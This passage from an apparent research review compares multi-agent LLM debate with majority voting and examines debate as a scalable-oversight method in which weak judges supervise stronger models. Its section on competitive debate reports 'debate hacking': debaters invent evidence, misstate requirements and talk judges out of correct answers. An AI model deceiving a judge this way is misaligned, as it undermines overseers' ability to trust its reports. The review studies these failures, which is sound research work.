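| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam) | 55.5% | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science) | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate beat the single model wherever there was room to improve, but the vote did about as well as debate or better. The vote's 2.3-point lead over debate on CommonsenseQA is unlikely to be due to chance.

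Debaters corrected a wrong answer in 7.6 percent of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0 percent, so reading each other's work helped on balance. But voting over independent answers did at least as well with the same number of calls.

Debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total once input tokens are included. With that total, voting could have used about 30 answers instead of nine. On average, a set of 100 questions took 20 minutes with debate and 12 with voting.

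The gain over a single model also varied widely between models. On GSM8K, the median model gained only 1 point from debate. Two weak models accounted for more than half of the average gain: Llama-3.2-3B rose from 46 to 78 percent, and Mistral-7B rose from 43 to 55.

Some of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B alone scored 17 percent on MMLU, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, probably because the scoring program couldn't read many of its answers. In a debate, the other two debaters can supply a readable answer if one fails to. The paper's protocol also asked the lone model to double-check its answer, which can hurt weak models, so a plain single call might have scored higher.

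The paper also had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists, and judge models checked each claim against a reference article. Nine independent biographies had 64.6 percent of their checkable claims right, compared with 55.6 percent for debate. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which pooled claims from nine independent biographies but only three debate biographies. But debate was only 1 percentage point better than a single model here, so there was little sign that debaters removed each other's false claims.

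### Mixed teams

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* also tested 80 teams of three different models, comparing each team's debate with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4 percent and the vote 89.4 percent. Debate won in only 83 of 320 pairings of team and question set. It trailed by almost the same margin on a second set of questions.

When most of a team started with the wrong answer, debate overturned that majority 63.7 percent of the time in mixed teams, compared with 42.9 percent in teams of identical models. But voting drew on the same mix of models. In the 19 cases where a mixed team's debate beat its best member by at least 10 points, voting gained an average of 16.4 points, compared with 13.5 for debate. A developer with several small models should therefore probably combine them, but can skip the debate.

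In two exceptions, debate scored slightly higher than voting. Debating teams of five with two copies of their weakest model beat a vote of 15 by 2.8 points on MMLU, but showed no clear lead across all the question sets. Teams of only strong models scored 93.7 percent with debate and 93.2 percent with voting.

Giving the debaters different personalities didn't help. The personas ranged from a cryptographer to a Zen master, and even the most varied teams averaged 81.9 percent over four tasks, compared with 84.4 percent for plain debate. Teams of three nearly identical personas scored even lower, so variety didn't cause the drop.

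### Checking the result with other budgets

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared debate with voting at the same number of tokens instead of the same number of calls. For each question, Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers, repeatedly drew random groups of one to 16 answers, and took the most common answer in each group. This gives a curve of voting accuracy against tokens written, so a debate of 2,500 tokens can be compared with a vote of 2,500 tokens.

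Mirzaei's experiment covered three small Qwen models and two sets of maths problems. None of the seven methods, including a three-member debate, was reliably better than voting in any of 36 comparisons. The comparison favoured debate, because Mirzaei counted only the tokens each method wrote and not those the debaters read in each other's answers.

Mirzaei also estimated that with 100 questions, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two methods was about 3 to 8 points, even when both answered the same questions. Many experiments on debate use 100 questions or fewer, so a lead of 2 or 3 points on a single set could be due to chance.

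Smaller studies disagree about which method wins. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, tested four small models on six question sets. Panel debate beat a single call for every model, by 4.9 to 14.0 points on average. It beat a majority vote for two models, by 2.9 and 0.4 points, and lost for the other two, by 7.1 and 1.1. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate only slightly beat voting on average, because many wins and losses cancelled out.

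### Running out of room

A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, and this "context window" has to hold both what it reads and what it writes. Debaters read more than independent models do, so they have less room to reason. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, express the room left for writing as

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

where W is the window, q is the length of the question, n is the number of debaters, m is the length of one answer and c is a small overhead. Take a window of 2,000 tokens, a question of 200 and answers of 300, and ignore the overhead. An independent call has 1,800 tokens left for reasoning. A debater in a panel of three has 1,200, and one in a panel of five has 600.

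Debate can make up for this only if reading the other answers makes the model more accurate. Suppose a model is 80 percent accurate with no token limit. With 1,800 tokens it reaches 95 percent of that level, or 76 percent accuracy, and with 1,200 tokens it reaches 80 percent of it, or 64 percent accuracy. For the model to reach 76 percent with 1,200 tokens, reading the other answers would have to raise its accuracy without a limit from 80 to 95 percent. Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect directly and found that it was small and sometimes negative.

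One study compared debate with voting in 980 settings, using five open models, four question sets, and different window and team sizes. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93 percent of the settings. It was significantly better in 57 percent, while debate was significantly better in 0.5 percent. A single call matched or beat debate in 47 percent, so tight windows can eliminate debate's usual advantage over one call.

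Voting's lead depended heavily on the size of the window. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by an average of 42 points, mostly because debaters had almost no room left to answer. At 6,000 tokens, it led by less than 1 point. The 93 percent figure therefore reflects debates in small windows more than debates with plenty of room.

Larger windows don't always avoid the problem, because reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, transcripts overflowed the window for five of the 23 models, which then returned empty answers. Across all the models, debate at first appeared to score 1.8 points below voting. After the researchers reran the affected debates with larger windows, the gap was 0.1 points.

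A token limit that is too low can also make debate look better than it is. On GPQA Diamond, debate at first led voting by 3.2 points. The researchers then found that their software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking. Independent calls often hit that limit before reaching an answer, while debaters could finish sooner by building on each other's work. With the proper limit of 40,960 tokens, the lead disappeared. Checking how many answers each method failed to finish can reveal this problem.

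### A result in favor of debate

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion from most of these studies. They argued that earlier tests had tried debate under too narrow a range of conditions. Huang and colleagues (2024), for example, found that debate had no advantage over voting, but they used only three debaters, two rounds and grade-school maths. Wunderlich and colleagues varied the number of debaters and rounds, and tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions.

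| Method | Best set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | – | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 debaters, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

In a mixture of agents, several copies of a model answer, the next layer of copies combines those answers into new ones, and a final copy writes the result. Unlike debaters, the copies don't pass a growing transcript from layer to layer. Each of the set-ups costs up to about 20 times as much as a single call.

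Debate beats voting by 1.3 points, or 13 questions out of 1,000. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could easily produce a lead of this size. Wunderlich and colleagues reasonably reply that the pattern recurs across similar set-ups and on a second benchmark, but the size of the lead remains uncertain.

Choosing the best set-up after seeing the results also inflates the scores. Suppose ten debate set-ups all have a true accuracy of 69 percent. If their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 71 percent on average on 1,000 questions. The real bias is smaller because every set-up answered the same questions. But debate had two settings to vary and voting had only one, so debate had more chances to score well by luck. Choosing the set-up on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would remove this bias.

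Wunderlich and colleagues also favored debate by estimating running time instead of counting tokens. According to their formulas and hardware figures, a model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one. The extra reading that made up most of debate's additional tokens in the 23-model study would therefore add little running time here. Both measures are reasonable, since time may matter most to a developer who runs models on their own hardware, while the prices of reading and writing matter more to one who pays by the token.

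None of these differences fully explains why the results disagree. The 23-model study matched the number of calls, which also leaves the text debaters read uncounted, and it still found no advantage for debate. The remaining explanations are the model, the questions and chance, and I don't think the evidence can separate them.

In Wunderlich and colleagues' results, changing the model mattered more than changing the method. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 53 percent in every set-up they tried, while one call to the 70B model scored 64.3 percent. They recommend voting when the budget is up to three times that of a single call.

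### More debaters or more rounds?

Debate did best in these experiments with four debaters and two rounds. Adding rounds lowered accuracy with two debaters and made no clear difference with larger panels. In the 23-model study, ten mixed teams averaged 84.6 percent when they voted on their first answers, 87.2 percent after one exchange, and 87.4 percent after a second exchange, which took three more calls.

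One likely reason is that extra debaters add independent answers and extra rounds don't, because after the first round each debater has read the others' answers. Four debaters over two rounds make eight calls, the same as two debaters over four rounds, but they produce four independent answers instead of two.

*Voting or Consensus?* found the same tendency with Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. With three debaters, accuracy fell slightly as rounds increased from one to ten, apart from a jump at the end. With three rounds, accuracy rose slightly as debaters increased from one to ten.

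The main experiment in that paper compared ways of reaching a decision. Under consensus, debaters revise a shared solution until enough of them agree. Under voting, they discuss the question for three rounds and then choose among several solutions. Consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher on knowledge questions, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks.

The second figure does not apply equally to all tasks. Voting led by 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but by only 0.2 on StrategyQA. Voting debates also ran for an average of 3.38 rounds and consensus debates for 1.42, so the decision rule wasn't the only difference. On reading comprehension, consensus debates scored 43.6, below the 53.8 of a single call with step-by-step reasoning.

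By default, each debater in these experiments could read the earlier speakers before giving its first answer. Having all of them write a first draft independently improved results by up to 3.3 points, and limiting how much they communicated improved results by up to 7.4 points. Both changes make a debate more like a set of independent calls.

### Reasoning models and frontier models

Few matched-budget tests use the strongest models of 2026. The closest is *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), which gave each method the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. A single model could use all the tokens on one line of reasoning. In the debate, two models shared them to answer separately and criticise each other, and another call produced the final answer.

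With 500 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 39.0 percent and debate 38.0:

| Model | Single, FRAMES | Debate, FRAMES | Single, MuSiQue | Debate, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 24.0% | 20.6% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 42.7% | 39.2% | 38.3% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 47.0% | 34.0% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 66.0% | 39.1% | 43.5% |

Debate lost six of the eight comparisons but won both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model. Stronger models may debate better, or the debate may have had more thinking than the single call. Tran and Kiela found that the thinking limit didn't work as expected on Gemini. A single call produced much less visible reasoning than it was allowed, while several calls together produced more. When they told the single model to analyse the question at greater length, it reached 42.3 percent on MuSiQue, close to debate's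 43.5.

This test also included independent answers, but a judge model, not a vote, chose the final one. This method averaged 31.0 percent, well below debate, possibly in part because it relied on a judge. Mirzaei had models choose the best of eight answers and compared this with taking the most common of the eight. Taking the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher for the smallest model on the two sets of maths problems, and 2.0 and 1.3 points higher for the largest. Tran and Kiela's result therefore doesn't show that debate beats an ordinary vote.

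On hard exam questions, Qwen3-8B, the small reasoning model in *The Cost of Consensus*, scored 5 points higher with debate than with a single call, but debate used 14.6 times as many tokens. Morandi tested three frontier models and found that five rounds of debate did no better than a vote on the first answers, but the vote was already right on 94 to 99 percent of the questions, so debate had little room to improve on it.

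The per-model results in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* give one reason to test stronger models on harder questions. Among the ten models that scored at least 80 percent alone on MMLU, debate averaged 87.4 percent and voting 86.0. Among the other 13, debate averaged 68.1 percent and voting 69.7. Both gaps are small, come from the same 100 questions and could be chance. If the gaps are real, debate becomes more useful as models get better at judging each other's arguments, and tests on small models would underestimate debate.

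## Should the skeptic try to win, to agree or to inform?

Debate's weak record against voting might partly reflect the goals developers give the debaters. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared three goals in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* and in its later revision, *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* In a competitive debate, each debater tries to make the judge accept its answer. In a consensus-seeking debate, such as the panels of Du and colleagues, the debaters try to agree on an answer. In a collaborative debate, each debater tries to give the judge true information that the other has missed.

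Their test case is error detection. One model has written a response, and two debaters disagree about whether it contains an error. The skeptic argues that it does, and the proposer argues that it doesn't.

### Why winning may tell the judge nothing

Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance of an error, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An honest skeptic reports an error in 90 percent of the responses that have one and, by mistake, in 30 percent of those that don't. Its report is three times as likely if there is an error, so it raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or an 82 percent chance. A skeptic that cares only about winning reports an error every time. Its report is equally likely whether or not there is an error, so the judge stays at 60 percent.

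Chen and colleagues' proof has two steps. First, a judge can always ignore the debate and decide from the debaters' opening answers, so an ideal judge never does worse than that. Second, if both debaters say whatever suits their side regardless of the truth, their messages carry no information, so the judge can't do better either. Competition therefore guarantees only the accuracy the judge would have had without a debate.

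Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium. The judge ignores the messages because they are uninformative, and the debaters have no reason to make them informative because the judge ignores them. But it is often one of several possible outcomes. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) discusses games that have both a babbling equilibrium and one in which the sender reveals everything. Chen and colleagues' result is a worst case, so it doesn't mean competition always fails.

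Competition isn't the source of the problem either. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) points out that when senders can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it, babbling (sending messages that carry no information) is always possible, whether there is one sender or two rivals. Competition has a clearer effect when misreporting is penalized, which is a reason to make debaters' claims checkable.

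The ranking of the three aims also puts competition at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues score it at its worst equilibrium and the other two aims at their best, so it was always likely to come last.

### What agreement throws away

In Chen and colleagues' model of consensus-seeking, the judge receives only the points that both debaters accept. Discarding the other points can never add information, and it can remove one that would have changed the verdict. For example, suppose a response has to meet four requirements. Both debaters agree that it meets the first three, but the skeptic thinks it breaks the fourth. The judge then receives only the three passes and has no reason to reject the response.

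In the collaborative model, a debater's reward is the amount of information its message adds to what the judge already has about the right answer. The theorem that this helps the judge is close to a restatement of its assumption that debaters want to be informative. The proof also includes the statement that any informative message makes the judge err less often, which is too strong. If the judge is 90 percent sure there is an error and a message moves that to either 85 or 95 percent, the verdict stays the same and so does the judge's error rate.

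Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study a harder problem, in which the debaters must learn from past verdicts which arguments prove an answer. They construct one case where opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

In another of their cases, the debaters stay opposed but the skeptic's objective changes. If the skeptic minimises its worst-case number of losses, every strategy is optimal, because the proposer might be right every time. Even helping a wrong proposer is then optimal, and the debaters are wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average. If the skeptic instead minimises only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long the debates go on. These examples are artificial, but the second suggests that training shouldn't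 penalise a skeptic for losing to a correct claim with a good defence.

### Three aims on one test

Chen and colleagues used prompts to describe the three aims to the models, without any training. Prompting alone can't ensure that a debater adopts the aim it is given.

The main test uses RealMistake, a benchmark from *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024). It includes 140 responses from the 2023 version of GPT-4 for each of three tasks: writing a maths word problem that meets a list of requirements, checking every part of a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question is answerable. Experts found errors in 62 to 63 percent of the responses.

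The score is F2, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that really contain an error) with recall (the share of flawed responses that the method flags):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

F2 gives recall more weight than precision. A method with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.54, while one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.71.

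Chen and colleagues tested six pairs of models, four of them over ten random seeds. The table gives the average F2 for those four, multiplied by 100. The first debater's model also serves as the judge.

| Debaters | Better single model | Competition | Consensus | Informing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
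| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Informing always scored higher than the other debate goals. Compared with the better single model, it gained 2.1 to 2.6 points in three pairs and lost 1.5 in the other. The last two pairs added DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and had one run each. When the models tried to inform, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini scored 82.1, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4o-mini alone, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama scored 84.7, compared with 81.7 for Llama alone. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini that tried to inform scored 80.9, which was 1.3 points lower than the model scored alone.

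Competition did far worse than the theory predicts. In a babbling debate, where the messages carry no information, the judge should score the same as it would alone, but GPT-4o-mini scored 19 points lower as the judge than it did alone. The messages must have misled it, which would not happen to an ideal judge.

Besides having a different aim, the informing system skips the debate if both models give the same first answer, while the competitive one debates every response. When Chen and colleagues gave the competitive system the same shortcut, it improved but still scored below the informing system for every pair of models. The shortcut seems worth copying because it would skip most debates, as the models initially disagreed on only about 25 to 40 percent of responses.

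### A good score for flagging everything

A program that flags every response without reading it has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.62. Its F2 is about 89, which is higher than any debate scored in these experiments and close to the human experts' average of 89.4. A high F2 on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method can distinguish flawed responses from sound ones.

We can work out what each method did from the published F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally. The table covers 280 responses, 174 of them with errors, from the maths and answerability tasks. Each debate is a single run between GPT-4o-mini and Llama, with GPT-4o-mini also acting as judge.

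| Method | Responses flagged | Errors caught | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 280 | 174 | 174 (62.1%) |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 236 | 153 | 176 (62.9%) |
| Competition | 128 | 88 | 154 (55.0%) |
| Consensus | 247 | 160 | 179 (63.9%) |
| Informing | 255 | 165 | 181 (64.6%) |

Informing missed nine errors, but it cleared only 16 of the 106 sound responses. It gave seven more correct verdicts than flagging everything and five more than GPT-4o-mini alone, which chance could easily explain. Competition was still the worst method, with 27 fewer correct verdicts than informing. But much of the gap in F2 reflects how readily each judge flagged a response.

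Prompts can easily change how readily a model says "error". Across 12 older models, Kamoi and colleagues found that listing "error" before "no error" in the answer options raised recall by an average of 16 points under one wording and 27 under another. The prompts for the three aims differ in many more ways than the order of the options. Some of informing's advantage may therefore come from a judge that says "error" more readily, and I would want the comparison repeated on mostly correct responses.

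### More calls and more rounds

In Chen and colleagues' comparison at a matched budget of about 14,700 tokens per response, informing beat self-consistency with 14 calls to either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. A vote that drew on both models levelled off at an F2 of about 82, and at 28 calls it was still about 1.5 points behind informing's ten-seed average of 83.5.

This is one of the few matched-budget results in debate's favor, and the vote also used both models. But F2 weights recall more heavily than precision. A vote that flagged a response whenever any call reported an error would have higher recall than a majority vote, and might score better for that reason alone.

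Extra rounds made little difference to informing and hurt competition. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the grade-school maths questions, with increasing numbers of calls:

| Method | 4 calls | 8 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone, self-consistency | 90.4% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Informing | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| Consensus | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
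| Competition | 88.4% | 47.4% | 56.4% |

They interpret the decline under competition as babbling that accumulates over the rounds. But empty messages alone shouldn't lower accuracy by 41 points on questions that either model usually gets right, so it seems more likely that the debaters talked the judge out of correct answers. Asking the debaters to inform avoided that, but it didn't beat self-consistency.

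Informing did better in a safety test that measured how often harmful requests succeeded. They succeeded at most 0.3 percent of the time with informing and at least 9.9 percent of the time with either model alone. On a set of hard competition maths questions, informing got 20.0 percent right with 16 calls, compared with 13.3 percent for Qwen. If the set has the usual 30 questions, that is six correct answers compared with four.

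### What competing debaters write

Chen and colleagues found three recurring habits in the competitive transcripts and called them "debate hacking". Debaters invented evidence or misread the task's requirements in their own favor, stated weak claims with great confidence, and moved the argument to side issues. In one debate about a maths problem, a debater dismissed a detail about a scooter's cost as unnecessary and called the response "fundamentally flawed".

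An independent rater then checked the claims debaters made about responses on which they had initially disagreed. The rater found the largest share of false claims when debaters competed and the largest share of supported claims when they tried to inform. Informing also helped the judge find the right fault. In debates between Llama and DeepSeek-R1 about maths problems, the judge identified half of the human-annotated calculation errors when debaters tried to inform and none when they competed, although there were few such errors.

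Debaters are often overconfident even when no one invents evidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked debaters for their chance of winning at each stage. Only one side can win, so the estimates should average 50 percent. They averaged 72.9 percent at the opening and 83.3 percent at the close, after the debaters had heard each other's arguments. When a model debated a copy of itself and was told its chance was 50 percent, its estimate still rose to 57.1 percent.

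### Making a skeptic informative

A skeptic doesn't have to give up its side in order to inform. Chen and colleagues' collaborative prompt still assigns each debater an answer to defend, but it changes what counts as a good turn. The debater has to do the following:

1. Name two to four checks that could settle the question, and apply each to both sides.
2. Quote the requirements or evidence behind its claims, without repeating earlier quotations.
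3. State the opponent's strongest correct point, and either accept it or explain where it stops applying.
4. Name one way in which its own argument could be wrong.
5. Give its answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

A program then searches the source text for each quotation. If the words match exactly, it marks the quotation as verified, and the judge's prompt warns against trusting unverified ones. This makes invented quotations easy to catch with very little computation.

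However, an exact match shows only that the words are in the source. In the earlier example about Nigeria's urban population, a skeptic could quote the outdated figure word for word and get it verified, and the proposer or the judge would still have to notice the date. The check also leaves accurate paraphrases unmarked.

Chen and colleagues removed three of these devices one after another in debates between Llama and GPT-4o-mini, with Llama as judge. Each score is an F2 score from a single run.

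| Prompt | Fact verification | Answerability | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.0 | 79.7 | 86.2 |
| No quotation check | 88.3 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Also no stated confidence | 86.7 | 82.1 | 86.0 |
| Also no self-criticism | 84.1 | 82.8 | 85.6 |

Together, the devices added only 0.6 points on average. They seem to have helped with fact verification, where debaters can quote evidence, but not with answerability, where they have little beyond the question and their own memory. That pattern makes sense, but answerability scores varied by about 3 points between seeds, so part of it may be chance. The fact-verification results are the relevant ones for a system that checks claims against documents.

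The paper concludes that the collaborative aim accounts for most of the gain, since informing without the devices (85.6) still scored far above consensus (75.4) and competition (57.3). But its main results, for the same models and judge, give higher scores for both consensus (85.5) and competition (80.2). By those results, informing without the devices scored about the same as consensus.

### Friendlier debaters, or a better procedure?

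Telling debaters to be more or less agreeable is a cruder way to change their behavior. Liang and colleagues got the best results from moderate disagreement. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* tested eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. Panels of two peacemakers tended to do worst, and the best panels often combined the two types.

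The gains were small. On commonsense questions, a panel of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.1 percent with the best of 81 combinations and 81.0 percent with no instruction about agreeableness. Qwen alone scored higher than either, at 85.5 percent. The best combination was also picked using the test questions, so its gain may be partly luck. Tuning the debaters' tone doesn't look worth the effort.

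Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, changed the procedure instead. Two strong models look for the "crux" of their disagreement, the premise or step on which they differ. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict.

The test used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two strong models initially answered correctly. The table gives the accuracy of the final verdict, averaged over two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

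| Strong models | Better one alone | Separate advice | Fixed-side debate | Crux procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Fixed-side debate did about as well as picking one of the two answers at random. The crux procedure did much better, but on average it still did worse than always trusting the better model in each pair. It beat the better model only when the pair was GLM and Kimi. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge would have done better to read each model's advice separately.

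These debaters seek consensus, which Chen and colleagues warn against on theoretical grounds, but they have to examine their disagreement before dropping it. They can still agree on the wrong answer, and the judge offers little protection when they do. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the crux procedure in effect lets the strong models decide.

That may explain why its advantage depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as debaters, it beat fixed-side debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger judges. A judge that can follow the arguments does worse when the debaters settle the matter themselves. In some settings, competition helps even a judge weaker than the debaters.

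## Can a judge tell which side is right?

A weak judge may be able to oversee strong debaters if, as Irving and colleagues conjecture, lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent only needs to expose one flaw.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't know about the delay or the service, but can weigh each point once a debater raises it. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original answer.

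### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Some disputes are too large for a judge to check in full. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how debaters can shrink them. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Each time Bob disputes a count, Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to the disputed one. Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

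| Disputed claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 times 5 and rules for Bob. Alice could choose where to put the false prime, but she had to put it somewhere. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a dispute over a billion numbers would take about 30 splits, and the judge would still test only one number.

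Irving and colleagues generalise this by proving that, with perfect play and enough turns, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. "Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with the same limit on memory but no limit on time. One such problem is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. Solving it directly may require searching an enormous number of games, but two perfect players can settle it by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

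*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that reading a small part of the transcript can be enough for such a judge. In the prime example, the judge needs little more than the last line.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of images. In those games, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest debater won 74.4 percent of the time.

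### False arguments that nobody can pin down

The splitting method works because Bob can tell which half contains the error, which he can't do in an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find it. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is false, but if he challenges a step at random, the judge will find it sound 99 times out of 100. A judge who rules for Alice whenever Bob fails to locate the error will accept false arguments, provided they are long enough. But if the judge instead accepts Bob's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, Bob can defeat every long argument, including the correct ones.

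*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

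So Bob no longer needs to find the flaw. If he gives each of the 100 steps a 99 percent chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being right. To win, Alice has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. Even if all 100 steps are correct, an estimator who gives each step a 99.9 percent probability puts the conclusion at 90 percent, while one who gives each step 99 percent puts it at 37 percent. The method is therefore useful only when the prover has a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences in the estimates. Several independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion might qualify, but a long proof in which every step is essential might not. Without stability, an honest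 estimator can still defeat false arguments, but some true answers will also fail to win.

### What an ordinary loop leaves out

A loop of three prompted models meets few of the conditions in these theorems. Most obviously, the debaters don't play perfectly. Irving and colleagues hoped to approximate perfect play by training the debaters against each other, with a reward for winning. In an ordinary loop, the developer only writes prompts, so a debater faces no penalty when the judge catches it in a falsehood.

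Irving and colleagues also let both debaters choose their answers, even the same one, whereas a skeptic with a fixed role has to attack true claims as well. Their debates narrow with every turn, but a skeptic in an ordinary loop tends to raise several objections at once, and a cap of three rounds leaves little room to follow any of them to the end. Even if each round halved the material in dispute, three rounds could narrow a list of only eight numbers to one.

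The judge also has to get the final step right. Model judges have weaknesses that the theorems assume are absent, such as a possible preference for text from their own model, or the tendency to avoid a definite verdict that made DebateCV's untrained moderator so inaccurate. Experiments are needed to show how much these weaknesses matter.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In 2023, models weren't yet clearly more capable than the people judging them, so researchers created a gap by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. The researchers compared debate with consultancy,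 in which a single adviser defended the wrong answer half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with stronger model debaters and adds model judges.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
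| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 debated poorly in the first study. It repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74 percent when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time.

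Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. The judge's score was

log2(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. Going from 80 to 90 percent on the right answer gains 0.17 points, which is worth three more rounds. Someone who said "50 percent" immediately would score −1. The average judge scored −0.89 in debates between people and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings, so long sessions and confident mistakes more than cancelled out what those judges had learned.

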